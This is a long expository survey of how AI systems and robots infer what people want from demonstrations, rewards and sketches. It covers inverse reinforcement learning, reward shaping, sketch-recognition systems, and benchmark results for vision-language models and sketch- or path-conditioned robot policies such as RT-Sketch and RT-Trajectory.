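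### How much a recording helps today's agents

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their agent could use a recording of a related task. In one example, the agent had to copy all files with a certain ending while keeping their folder structure, and the tester demonstrated copying one file called "pikachu" from one folder to another. On a sample of 30 tasks, the agent succeeded in 63.3% with the demonstrations and 36.7% without. *Work2Skill* (2026) reports a similar test with newer models. Its system writes instructions from each recording, and a model then applies them in separate runs to 64 tasks with changed details, such as a different destination, date and seat on a flight. With Claude Opus 4.8, the share of tasks completed in full rose from 45% to 55%.

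So the agents do carry something over from one case to another, but in both tests they also received a written instruction for the new task. Copying one file can't convey "all files with this ending", so the instruction had to supply that rule. Xing and colleagues better separate the effect of the demonstration from that of the instruction. On 43 vaguely worded tasks, the agent passed 76.7% without a demonstration and 90.7% with one whose steps were grouped under subgoals. On 42 precisely worded tasks, its pass rate stayed between 85.7% and 88.1% in every condition. The gain on vague tasks is not quite evidence that the agent understood what the demonstrator wanted, because the automatic check accepted any reasonable result. For example, if the request was to make a title and subtitle consistent, any shared font size and weight would pass.

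### Two goals behind one path

A machine without a written instruction has to infer the goal from behaviour. Researchers usually represent the goal as a *reward*, a numerical score for outcomes. $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in situation $s'$. The best behaviour has the highest expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps in the future multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. Inferring $R$ from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

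In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards make a given behaviour optimal and found that too many do. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every course of action earns zero, so any behaviour is optimal. To choose among the rewards that fit, they added a preference for rewards that make the demonstrated actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This rules out the zero reward, but it is an inductive bias and can't be inferred from the behaviour.

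A three-by-three grid shows what can go wrong. A robot starts in the bottom left cell, and a cup sits in the bottom right. A person steers the robot two cells to the right, where the task ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on arrival is worth 0.9 because it comes on the second move. Then someone moves the cup to the top left cell.

| Reward | Best path in the demonstration | Best path after the cup has moved |
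|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the cup | Right, right | Up, up |
| 10 for reaching the cup | Right, right | Up, up |
| 1 for reaching the bottom right cell | Right, right | Right, right |
| 0 everywhere | Any | Any |

The robot behaves the same whether reaching the cup is worth 1 or 10. But if it has learned to value the corner instead of the cup, it goes to an empty corner when the cup is elsewhere and gets no reward by the person's standard. When this happens in a trained system, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. As with the two rules for placing the fork, distinguishing a reward for the cup from a reward for the corner requires a case where they disagree, such as a demonstration with the cup elsewhere.

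### Differences that never matter

Some rewards look very different and still lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered adding a bonus to the reward in this form:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation. Researchers call the addition *shaping*, because designers use it to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Along a path of $T$ steps, the potential added on entering each situation cancels against the potential subtracted on leaving it, so the bonuses sum to

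$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first term on the right shrinks to zero on an endless path if the potentials are bounded, and it is zero on a path that ends if the final situation has a potential of zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started. Every course of action from that point gains or loses the same amount, so the best one does not change.

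If the bottom middle cell of the grid has a potential of 1 and every other cell has 0, entering the middle cell adds 0.9 to the robot's reward and leaving it subtracts 1. On the way to the cup, the robot receives 0.9 for the first move and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second, so its total is still 0.9. If the designer added the 0.9 but forgot to subtract the 1, going to the cup would give a total of 1.8, while stepping in and out of the middle cell forever would give about 4.7.

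Demonstrations by someone who always acts in the best way can't reveal whether a reward includes shaping, and there is no need to know. The cancellation doesn't depend on where the cup is or how the robot moves, so it still holds if either changes. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form will change which behaviour is best in some environment.

### What unlimited behaviour would reveal

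Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked what a learner could find out from unlimited data. A person who never makes a mistake reveals which actions are best but not by how much. Someone who makes mistakes in a regular way reveals more. In a common model, the person chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the total reward the person can expect after that action and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better one. Mistakes that lose more reward are then rarer. If the learner knows $\beta$, it can use the error rates to tell a cup worth 10 from a cup worth 1.

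Shaping is one of two kinds of ambiguity that remain. The other arises when actions have uncertain results, because behaviour depends only on an action's average reward and not on how that reward is spread over the possible outcomes. Suppose the floor beside the cup is wet, so that a move towards the cup succeeds eight times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for slipping averages 0.8, as does a reward of 0 for success and 4 for slipping. Nobody could tell these two rewards apart by watching a person on the wet floor. On a dry floor, the robot would still go to the cup under the first reward but would have no reason to go under the second.

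This analysis also assumes that the learner knows how the person would behave in every situation, including those where the cup is somewhere else. Real recordings cover far fewer situations, so the learner may be able to determine what the cup is worth, which hardly matters, but not whether the person wanted the cup or the corner.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the learner knows how people's actions relate to their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour. A person who always goes to the cup may want it and be good at getting what they want. They may also want to avoid it and always choose the worst action for achieving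 that, or want nothing and have a fixed habit of going to cups.

Moving the cup does not distinguish the three people, because they all follow it wherever it goes. But a robot that competently pursues one person's supposed goal will act differently depending on whose goal it adopts, and with the second person's goal it will keep away from the cup. Preferring the simplest explanation does not distinguish them either. Turning "wants the cup and plans well" into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some of these absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, and conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observing more behaviour cannot supply them.

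Systems that infer a user's aim from a demonstration usually assume that people mostly act in their own interest. This rules out absurd interpretations, such as that users want the opposite of what they do, but it helps less with ordinary errors that a person makes every time. A user who searches for each file by name because they don't know about the menu of recent files appears to prefer searching, and an agent that copies the habit wastes a few seconds. Under the same assumption, a user who always forgets to attach receipts to expense claims appears to want claims without receipts.

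## What can a drawing leave open, and how well do machines read it?

A drawing avoids many of the problems of a demonstration because it shows the result a person wants without the habits and slips of carrying out the task. But freehand lines are easy to misread, and even a machine that recognises every mark may fail to identify what the person meant by it.

### From strokes to commands

Sketchpad's users stated which relations mattered to them, so the program never had to judge whether two nearly parallel lines were meant to be parallel. Later systems let people draw more as they would on paper and left such judgements to the software.

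One of these systems controlled a robotic forklift. The user drew on a tablet, over the view from the forklift's camera, and software written in a language called StepStool worked out the command. Correa, in *Drawing on the World*, divides the process into three stages:

1. The tablet records a *stroke*, which is a series of points with the time of each.
2. A shape recogniser assigns the stroke to a *shape*. The forklift's recogniser has only three: dots, lines (including any open curve) and circles (including any closed outline).
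3. A context analyser compares the shape with the objects around it and turns it into a *gesture*, a shape with a meaning, such as "pick up that pallet".

The meaning of a circle depends on whether the forklift is carrying a load. If the user circles a pallet while the forks are empty, the forklift picks the pallet up, but if the forklift is already loaded, it puts its load down there. A circle of about the right size on bare ground can mark either a place to put the load or a pallet that the sensors have missed. A line is a path for the forklift to follow, unless it touches a pallet, a truck or the forklift itself.

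A programmer writes these rules as lists of conditions. StepStool tries them in a fixed order and returns the first one that fits, without checking the rest. In a planned drawing program, for example, a circle around an existing object would satisfy both the rule for selecting that object and the rule for adding a new round object, so the programmer has to rank selection higher. That ranking is an inductive bias that settles the ambiguity before the user has drawn anything.

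Context can also make up for errors at the second stage. Early versions of the shape recogniser often mistook a carelessly drawn circle for a chain of straight lines. Correa found this acceptable because the surroundings usually distinguished a failed circle from a real chain of lines. But the command then depends on information outside the drawing. If the system wrongly records that the forks are empty, even a correctly recognised circle produces the opposite of what the user wants.

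Each of the forklift's gestures is a single stroke, which also avoids a problem that most drawings have. People may draw a square in one stroke, which the software has to split at the corners, or in four, which it has to join. LADDER, an earlier language by Tracy Hammond and Randall Davis that inspired StepStool, handles symbols made of several parts. It recognises lines, circles and curves, and lets a programmer define larger symbols by the geometric relations between them. An arrow, for example, could be defined as a long line with two short lines meeting at one end.

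### Three boxes and an arrow

Suppose a shop owner sketches a web page for a design tool to build. A wide box runs across the top, a narrow box and a larger one sit side by side below it, and an arrow points from the narrow box to the larger one. The owner means a banner, a list of products, and a photograph of whichever product the visitor clicks, but the drawing also fits many other pages.

| What the tool has to decide | One page that fits | Another page that fits |
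|---|---|---|
| Which strokes belong together | Two separate boxes below the banner | One box with a dividing line, as in a table with two cells |
| What a shape stands for | The larger box is a photograph | It is a field for the visitor to type in |
| Whether size, alignment and number are exact | Two columns, with the left one 31% of the width and starting slightly lower | A narrow column and a wide one, level at the top, with more columns if there are more products |
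| Whether undrawn things are unwanted | No search box and no shopping basket | The usual search box and basket |
| What the arrow means | Clicking the list changes the photograph | The list slides to the right |
| Viewpoint and depth | Three areas of one flat page | A page with the narrow box in front of it, as a pop-up |

With just two answers to each of the six questions, there are $2^6 = 64$ combinations, though some make little sense. As in a version space, each further example or remark from the owner can rule out some combinations.

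In *Sketching across design domains*, Eckert, Blackwell and colleagues (2004) studied drawings of this kind through workshops with experienced designers, whose products ranged from jet engines to ice cream. They call a sketch *ambiguous*, as opposed to vague, when a viewer can match its marks to different symbols. This can happen because the marks group in more than one way. If the head of the owner's arrow touches the side of the larger box, the two short strokes and the side form a triangle that looks like a video's "play" button. A tablet can help because it has recorded that the two strokes came straight after the arrow's shaft, which a photograph of a whiteboard drawing doesn't show.

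The stages also depend on each other more than StepStool's sequence suggests. Eckert and colleagues point out that the shape a viewer perceives depends on the symbol they have recognised. For example, a viewer who takes the larger box for a photograph will ignore a bulge at its lower edge, while one who takes it for a speech bubble will see the bulge as the bubble's tail.

Size and alignment are hard to leave open in a drawing because every line has a definite length and angle, even if the person drawing it hasn't chosen one. An owner who would accept any column between a quarter and half the width of the page still has to draw it at one width. Eckert and colleagues mention that a designer may use the same curve for every arch whose form is still undecided. A viewer then can't tell whether the curve simply means "arch" or shows the arch the designer wants. Rough lines suggest that many designs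 would be acceptable, but a viewer can't easily tell deliberate roughness from poor drawing.

A blank area is even harder to interpret. Words can specify "no search box", but a drawing has no obvious way to do so, so an empty corner could equally mean "nothing goes here" or "I haven't thought about this yet". Knowing that web shops usually have a basket doesn't settle whether to add one, because the owner may have left it out as too obvious to draw or because the shop takes orders only by telephone. A competent web designer would have to ask about the basket, though probably not about the 31%.

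Arrows have at least three common uses, and the rest of this drawing would look the same for any of them. This arrow could show movement, with the list sliding across the page. It could show order, with the visitor using the list before the photograph. Or it could be part of a label, pointing at the larger box because the owner meant to write "make this one big" at the other end.

If the lower boxes overlap slightly, the owner's hand may have slipped, or one box may be a pop-up in front of the other. The boxes may also be separate screens, since designers often draw successive screens next to each other, and the arrow would then lead from one screen to the next. Eckert and colleagues note that such conflicts between drawing conventions are especially common in sketches of three-dimensional objects. In design meetings, people resolve many of these ambiguities by talking and gesturing as they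 draw, but a finished sketch that someone uploads to a design tool comes without the talk and gestures.

### A fault or an advantage?

Many researchers and designers see this openness as a reason to sketch. Vinod Goel argues in *Sketches of Thought* (1995) that ambiguity helps in the early stages of a design, as do Mark Gross and Ellen Yi-Luen Do, who worked on sketching software for designers in 1996. O'Reilly's *Clarity is not Always the Path to Enlightment*, an excerpt from *Sketching User Experiences*, follows Goel in listing ambiguity as an attribute of sketches and calls it the least intuitive one.

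The psychological argument is that marks on paper can suggest something new, while a mental image is closely tied to what the person already takes it to be. The shop owner might look at the two lower boxes and realise that visitors could use them to compare two products. The owner would have been less likely to notice this if a program had immediately turned the boxes into a list and a photograph. Landay (1996), in *SILK*, complained that existing tools for building user interfaces made designers specify more detail than they wanted early on, and that most preferred paper for that reason. His program let them sketch an interface on an electronic pad. Several designers in the workshops complained similarly about computers in general, because a neat drawing looks final even when its ideas are not.

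Stacey and Eckert (2003), in *Against Ambiguity*, think the case for ambiguity confuses it with uncertainty. Designers need to communicate imprecise or provisional ideas, but Stacey and Eckert think they should make clear which parts are provisional and how far those parts may change. For example, a note on a drawing that a column can be "any width between a quarter and half the page" leaves the width uncertain but is not ambiguous. If the drawing only shows a column at 31% of the page's width, it is ambiguous, because the viewer can't tell whether the designer has decided on that width.

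Their main case is the knitwear industry. Eckert's *The Communication Bottleneck in Knitwear Design* reports on a study of more than twenty British, German and Italian companies. Designers plan the look and feel of a garment, and technicians work out how to make it on a knitting machine. The designers hand over a sketch, some measurements and a written description, which are often incomplete and contradict each other. For example, a sleeve that looks slightly flared in the sketch may be meant to flare, or it may be a straight sleeve drawn carelessly. The technicians interpreted these specifications from their own experience and largely ignored the sketches.

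Stacey and Eckert propose extra notation to mark what is provisional. The shop owner could draw the undecided side of a box as a dashed line. One engineer in the workshops had instead banned sketches from communication with customers. His designers had to send rough computer models, with components from earlier products in place of those they had not yet designed. This removes doubt about the shapes, but a borrowed component can look as settled as a finished one, which is the kind of misunderstanding Stacey and Eckert want to prevent.

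The disagreement is narrower than the title *Against Ambiguity* suggests. Stacey and Eckert also helped write the 2004 paper, which accepts that ambiguity helps when designers reinterpret their own sketches to find new ideas. It also cites research on engineers sketching alone, who did this in only a small number of cases, so the benefit may vary considerably between fields. The knitwear evidence concerns sketches that someone else has to turn into a garment, which is much closer to giving a machine a sketch as a specification. A tool that turns the owner's drawing directly into a working page has to decide every width and meaning at once, and the finished page doesn't show which of those choices were the owner's.

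### When the answer doesn't come from the drawing

The knitwear technicians relied on experience instead of the sketch, and something similar can happen with a *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images and text and produces text. Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, gave nine of these models drawings of single objects, each with the object's name and a shuffled list of its parts. The models had to put the parts in the order the person had drawn them. The drawings came from a collection that covers 25 kinds of object and records the strokes that make up each part.

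For aeroplanes, suitcases and coffee cups, people drew the parts in the same order in at least 90% of the drawings, but for angels, pigs and houses they did so in fewer than 40%. The researchers tested each model on 100 drawings of each kind of object, all made in the most common order for that object. The score below measures agreement on which of two parts was drawn first, with 1 for perfect agreement.

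| Model | Agreement with the human order |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.80 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.72 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.46 |

In eight of the nine models, agreement was significantly higher for objects that people draw in a consistent order. The exception, LLaVA-1.5-7B, did no better than a random order. This looks like evidence that most of the models can tell from a drawing how a person constructed it. The researchers then reran two of the models with a blank canvas in place of the drawing, and with no image.

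| What the model received | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The drawing | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| A blank canvas | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| No image | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The drawing did not improve the models' answers, nor did a sketch of a different object make them worse. When the researchers used drawings with the same parts in an unusual order, the answers did not shift reliably towards that order. Utintu and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of drawing conventions comes from their language component, which could infer from the words "coffee cup", "body" and "handle" that people usually draw the body first.

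The test is somewhat unfair as a measure of sketch reading, because a finished drawing rarely shows which stroke came first. A person would probably also rely on convention, and the prompt invited the models to use general knowledge of how people draw. The result is more useful as a warning that a model can agree closely with people about a drawing without using it. A good score on other tests therefore means little until someone has repeated them with the image removed. A tool that has learned what web shops usually look like could produce a plausible layout for the shop owner's page from the words "web shop" alone.

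### Finding the parts

Locating a part does require the image. Utintu and colleagues tested this on five open models, because they needed access to the models' internal workings: LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, ShareGPT4V-7B, and DeepSeek-VL in two sizes. They asked questions such as "Where is the handle of the cup?" and measured which regions of the image the model drew on. These models divide an image into small patches, and components called *attention heads* determine how much each patch contributes to the answer. The researchers selected the three heads whose attention was strongest and most concentrated on the image, and checked whether their attention fell on the right part.

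In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the best of the five, attention peaked on the correct part in 46% of cases for drawings of single objects, and on the correct whole object in 61% of cases for drawings of scenes. CLIPSeg, an older program trained specifically to find regions in images, scored 56% and 67%. LLaVA-1.5-13B did better than CLIPSeg on a looser measure, which took the fifth of the image that received the most attention and divided the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered. For single objects, LLaVA-1.5-13B reached an overlap of at least 10% in 73% of cases but at least 50% in only 6%, so it often found roughly the right area but seldom the outline.

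Attention is only an indirect measure of what a model can report. Another test asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether a named part was on the left or right of the drawing, excluding parts near the middle. The model was correct 70% of the time, compared with 59% for always choosing the more common side. A web design tool that often confused left and right would be of little use.

Accuracy also fell as drawings became more abstract. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers took photographs with labelled parts, removed the colour, and then replaced them with line drawings at three levels of abstraction. As the images became sparser, the model's attention landed on the right part less often but stayed almost as concentrated. Concentrated attention therefore did not show that the model had found the right part.

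Drawings with more marks seemed easier for models to read. In the scene drawings, LLaVA-type attention readings were right in 32% of cases when the drawing contained one object and 55% when it contained seven. Some of that rise could be due to differences in how much of the page the objects covered. That explanation is less likely for drawings of single objects, where accuracy rose less, from 34% with two parts to 42% with four. A drawing of three plain boxes and an arrow gives a model very little surrounding detail.

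These results don't show what the best current models can do, because the three commercial models in the part-order test are the smallest in their families and the five models in the location test are small and old. Newer small models do better on part order. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 0.84 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.64, but the tests with blank images suggest that the gain comes from knowing conventions rather than from reading the drawing.

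### What training on sketches changes

Older models may be weak partly because they saw few drawings during training. Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *O3SLM* by further training LLaVA-1.5 on 600,000 combinations of a photograph, a sketch and a text, then on 215,000 examples of particular tasks. To get enough sketches, they used software that turns objects in photographs into line drawings, and added human drawings in the second stage.

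One test gave models a photograph and a sketch of an object, such as a dog, and asked them to count the objects of that kind in the photograph. When the photographs contained several kinds of object, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 was right 12.1% of the time, and O3SLM, at the same size, was right 31.3% of the time. GPT-4o scored 16.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 17.0%, but both date from 2024.

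O3SLM averaged 43.5% and GPT-4o 33.6% on photographs that mostly showed one kind of object, where a model can do well by counting everything there. But GPT-4o did better with crude drawings from Google's game *Quick, Draw!*, scoring 45.9% to O3SLM's 33.0%. O3SLM led by the most on sketches from its own generating software and on TU-Berlin, a collection of human drawings it had not seen in training.

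Better sketch reading explains only part of these gains, because O3SLM was also trained to count and locate objects. Comparing results for words and sketches helps separate the two effects. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 located objects in photographs with 13.4% accuracy when given a word for the object, and with 2.8% to 4.2% accuracy when given a sketch, depending on the sketch collection. O3SLM scored 21.0% with words and 14.6% to 21.3% with sketches. The training therefore improved the model's ability to find objects in general, and also removed most of the loss in accuracy from using a sketch instead of a word.

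In a retrieval test, the smaller O3SLM chose a photograph of the right kind of object as its top match for 65% of sketches, compared with 11% for LLaVA-1.5. Each sketch had five correct matches among 100 photographs, so a random choice would have been right 5% of the time.

All of these tasks involve things with common names, so a model succeeds on a sketch of a dog if it answers "dog". The boxes on the owner's page can stand for different things, and much of what matters is how they relate to each other.

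A model that recognises what is in a drawing may still not notice what is missing. Utintu and colleagues also asked about parts that the drawings did not contain, using names borrowed from other objects. The model never said that a part was absent. One answer was "The bell of the airplane is located at the top of the wing." Training can partly address this. O3SLM's training included 12,500 pairs in which the sketch did not match the photograph and the correct answer was "no". But a model that correctly reports that the owner's drawing has no search box still has to decide whether the owner wants one.

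## Do sketches state a robot's goal better than words or photographs?

A robot that works from a drawing also has to guess what the person left out, and it acts on that guess by moving real objects. Researchers can measure where the objects end up, so they can compare a sketch with a sentence or photograph of the same goal. In RT-Sketch, Sundaresan and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind. Sketches did well, but some of their advantage probably came from how the team trained the robots.

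### How RT-Sketch learns to follow a drawing

A robot can learn to follow sketches from recordings that each come with a drawing of the goal, but drawing tens of thousands of goals by hand would take too long. Sundaresan and colleagues automated most of the work:

1. They took 500 final frames from existing robot recordings and traced the tabletop, the drawers and the relevant objects in black lines. With these tracings they adapted a neural network that already turned photographs into line drawings.
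2. They collected the last frame of each of about 80,000 recordings in which people had steered a robot by remote control. That frame shows what the robot achieved, so they treated it as the goal and had the network turn it into a sketch.
3. They trained a *policy*, a program that chooses the robot's next movement, to reproduce the recorded actions. It receives the goal sketch and the last six camera images, but no words.

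The second step also produced some goals in colour, some as the output of an edge-detection filter and some as unaltered photographs, so that the policy would learn to handle different amounts of detail.

The team compared RT-Sketch with two policies trained on the same recordings. RT-1, an earlier Google model, takes written commands. RT-Goal-Image has the same design as RT-Sketch but takes a photograph of the end state.

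### What the comparison found

The robots performed six skills, with 15 arrangements of objects for each: moving one object near another, standing an object upright, knocking one over, opening a drawer, closing a drawer and picking something out of a drawer. Sixty-two people unfamiliar with the system watched videos of the robots and rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot had done the task described (semantic alignment) and how well the objects' positions matched the goal (spatial alignment). The team also measured how far the moved object ended up from its intended position, in pixels of the camera image.

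| Test | Words | Sketch | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Pick from a drawer | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Open a drawer | 4.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Close a drawer | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Knock an object over | 7.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Stand an object upright | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Move an object, with distracting objects added | – | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8.0 | 4.5 | – |

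In plain scenes, the three policies received similar ratings for five of the six skills, all but standing a can or bottle upright. The sketch and photograph policies tended to put the object in the right place but leave it lying down. RT-1 stood it up but placed it less accurately. An outline of an upright can shows which way up it should be, so the drawing included the goal and the sketch policy failed to act on it.

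For the distraction test, the team added five to nine irrelevant objects to scenes from the first skill. RT-Sketch's average ratings were 1.63 times those of the photograph policy for spatial alignment and 1.5 times for semantic alignment. These ratios compare averages on a scale that starts at 1, so they don't mean that RT-Sketch succeeded 1.5 times as often. The photograph policy kept picking things up and putting them down again in 67% of its attempts, compared with 13% for RT-Sketch.

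The last test used 15 scenes where the instruction was ambiguous or unfamiliar. "Move apple near orange" does not specify which orange if there are several, and "complete the rainbow" names no object. In these scenes, RT-Sketch's ratings were 2.39 times RT-1's for semantic alignment and 2.79 times for spatial alignment.

### How much of the difference comes from training?

Some of the scenes in that last test would have been easy to describe in words. In a row of three oranges, "the left orange" identifies one as well as a drawing would. But RT-1's training had not included spatial references of this kind, as Sundaresan and colleagues acknowledge. When they told it to move a bag of crisps to the left, it tried to open a drawer. The test therefore shows that a sketch works better than words the robot has not learned. This is useful when choosing a robot, but it is only weak evidence about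 whether sketches state goals better than language in general.

Even a policy trained on written commands may barely use them. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a newer robot model succeeded on 24 tabletop tasks 47.8% of the time with instructions, and 44.6% when it was trained and tested without any. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the camera image was usually enough to identify the task. RT-1 is a different model, but the experiment shows how training data can produce a weak result for written commands.

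The distraction test has a similar problem. The team added the distracting objects to scenes it had already catalogued, so presumably neither the goal photographs nor the sketches showed them. Taken literally, both kinds of goal specified a table without those objects. RT-Sketch was trained on goals that left out much of what the camera saw, so it could have learned to treat a missing object as irrelevant. The photograph policy was trained only on goals that matched the final scene exactly. Training it on photographs with some objects erased might have taught it the same thing. A cleaner test would give one policy both kinds of goal, which RT-Sketch's mixed training makes possible.

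Sundaresan and colleagues mention an earlier study by Yuchen Cui and others that found photographs better than sketches, but that study had not trained a policy on sketches. The opposite results suggest that a robot follows whichever kind of goal it was trained on, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

The sketches in the tests were also unusually good. Sundaresan and colleagues assumed that every sketch would show all the relevant objects recognisably and contain no stray marks, written notes or objects absent from the scene. For the main tests, one person traced the sketches over a photograph of the finished arrangement, which a host would not have before the table was laid. The team suggests drawing over the robot's current view instead, which is easy to obtain but does not show where anything should go.

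Tracing the photograph made a considerable difference. In a smaller test, the person instead drew freehand on a blank canvas with the photograph alongside. The average error for moving an object rose from 3.5 to 7.2 pixels, worse than the 5.4 for words in the main test. Raters scored the results at about 4 out of 7 for freehand sketches and nearly 7 for traced ones. For opening a drawer, the error hardly changed, although the robot sometimes chose the wrong drawer when given a freehand sketch. Who did the tracing seemed to matter less, since traced sketches by six other people worked about as well as the originals.

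### Drawing the path instead of the result

RT-Sketch's drawings show the end state, so they leave open how the robot should get there. A picture of a finished dinner table doesn't specify whether to carry the glasses or the knives first, or how to carry a full jug. The evaluation did not test this, because each of the six skills needed only one short action.

A person can specify a robot's movement by drawing its path. In *RT-Trajectory*, Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on about 73,000 recordings, each with a line showing the path of the robot's gripper across the camera image. Circles mark where the gripper closes and opens, and the colour along the line shows how far through the movement each point is. A second version also uses colour to show height. To give the robot a new task, a person draws a similar line on its current camera view.

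The team tested seven skills that were not in the training data, such as folding a towel and picking something up from a chair, with 64 trials for each policy. The policy succeeded in 50% of trials when given flat paths and 67% when the paths included height. A policy given goal photographs succeeded in 26%, and two that took written commands, RT-1 and its successor RT-2, succeeded in 16.7% and 11.1%.

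This gap is larger than RT-Sketch's in plain scenes, but a person who draws the path has already solved part of the task. "Fold the towel" is a clear enough instruction, but RT-1 had not learned to connect those words with a movement, even though some of its training recordings contained similar movements. The drawn path let the robot reuse those movements without relying on the words.

A path also contains wobbles that the person does not care about. Gu and colleagues extracted paths from videos of people picking things up. These paths were shakier than the ones their policy was trained on. Given two-dimensional paths, the policy succeeded in 94% of these picks, while a conventional planner that followed the extracted movements directly succeeded in 42%. Treating the line as a rough guide helped, but the person can't mark where the robot must follow it closely, for example to avoid a fragile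 glass. Gu and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### What a flat line loses

A line on a photograph shows how far the gripper should move left, right, up or down in the picture, but not how far it should move away from the camera. Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues (2025), in *L2D2*, measure the loss as

$$I_{\text{loss}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(y)+\mathrm{Var}(z)},$$

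where $z$ is distance from the camera, $x$ and $y$ are the other two directions, and the variances describe how widely the gripper's positions spread in each.

Suppose a table-laying robot's positions have a standard deviation of 30 cm along the table, 20 cm across it and 10 cm in height. The variances are 900, 400 and 100, which add up to 1,400. A camera looking straight down loses only the height, which accounts for 100/1,400, or about 7%, of the variation. A camera looking along the table loses the position along its length, which accounts for 900/1,400, or about 64%. Mehta and colleagues therefore point the camera in the direction in which the robot's positions vary least.

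The formula measures how much variation is lost, but not how much that loss matters. The 7% in this example includes the height at which the gripper closes on a fork, and Gu and colleagues note that a pick a few centimetres off will fail. This is why their flat paths caused trouble when the robot had to pick something up from a chair, at a height that was not in its training.

Users can supply the missing depth in several ways, each of which takes extra work. Mehta and colleagues compared three of them in a study with 12 people who were new to drawing for robots. With their version of RT-Trajectory, users had to type in heights for points on the line and were unsure how to choose those heights. With another system, they drew the path on two photographs taken from different angles, and the two lines often didn't match. With L2D2, they drew on one photograph and then gave a few demonstrations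 by remote control.

Those demonstrations also show how objects respond, whereas a drawn path shows only where the gripper goes. If the robot misses a cube, the line still leads to the basket, so the robot carries on with an empty gripper. In tests by experienced users, 50 drawings combined with 10 demonstrations worked about as well as 60 demonstrations, and significantly better than drawings alone. The newcomers also needed less time with L2D2 than with remote control, partly because its software moves the objects around in the photograph to create new scenes to draw on. Two-thirds of the newcomers preferred drawing.

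*Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) also uses two views, and a neural network turns each pair of lines into a three-dimensional path. The lines do not show when to close the gripper, so the robot learns this by trial and error. It reaches about 96% of the performance of a similar system that starts from full demonstrations. But during this practice it receives a reward of 1 whenever it completes the task. That reward specifies the goal, while the sketch only gives the robot a starting point for learning how to achieve it. In a real-world test of picking up and placing toast, imitating the sketched paths alone succeeded 36% of the time, and practice raised this to about 80%.

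When people sketch a route for a mobile robot, such as the way from the kitchen to the dining room, they usually get the distances wrong and omit some landmarks. The system in *Mobile Robot Navigation Using Hand-Drawn Maps* (2025) therefore relies on how places connect, and uses a vision-language model to infer the landmarks they left out.

| Drawing | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
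| End state | Where objects should finish | Order of actions, route, grip |
| Path on one view | The gripper's route across the picture | Depth, how objects respond, which bends matter |
| Path on two views | The route in three dimensions | When to grip, and the order of movement where lines overlap |
| Route map | Which places to pass, and in what order | Distances, missing landmarks |

Colour can add timing to a path, but RT-Trajectory's colours show only the fraction of the movement completed, so the same line could describe a movement that takes five seconds or fifty.

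### Where the comparison stands now

Robots that take drawn instructions have improved since RT-Sketch, but many comparisons still change the control system along with the form of instruction. *Robotic Visual Instruction* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses arrows for movements, circles for objects to grasp or turn, and colours for the order of steps. In three simulated tasks, its system succeeded 76.6% of the time, while Octo, an older robot model, succeeded 13.3% of the time with goal photographs and 3% with words. But the system that used drawings combines a large vision-language model with separate software for finding the marks and planning the grasp, while Octo uses a single network for everything.

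Their real-world test is fairer, because the drawing system and the word-based systems it was compared with all used GPT-4o. The drawing system's success rate averaged 82.5% over eight tasks, while CoPa, the better of the word-based systems, averaged 45%. CoPa came within ten percentage points of the drawing system on two tasks. On the one task that required following a particular path, CoPa never succeeded, while the drawing system succeeded 60% of the time. Drawings helped most where position or route mattered, which is what we would expect if their advantage comes from the information they carry.

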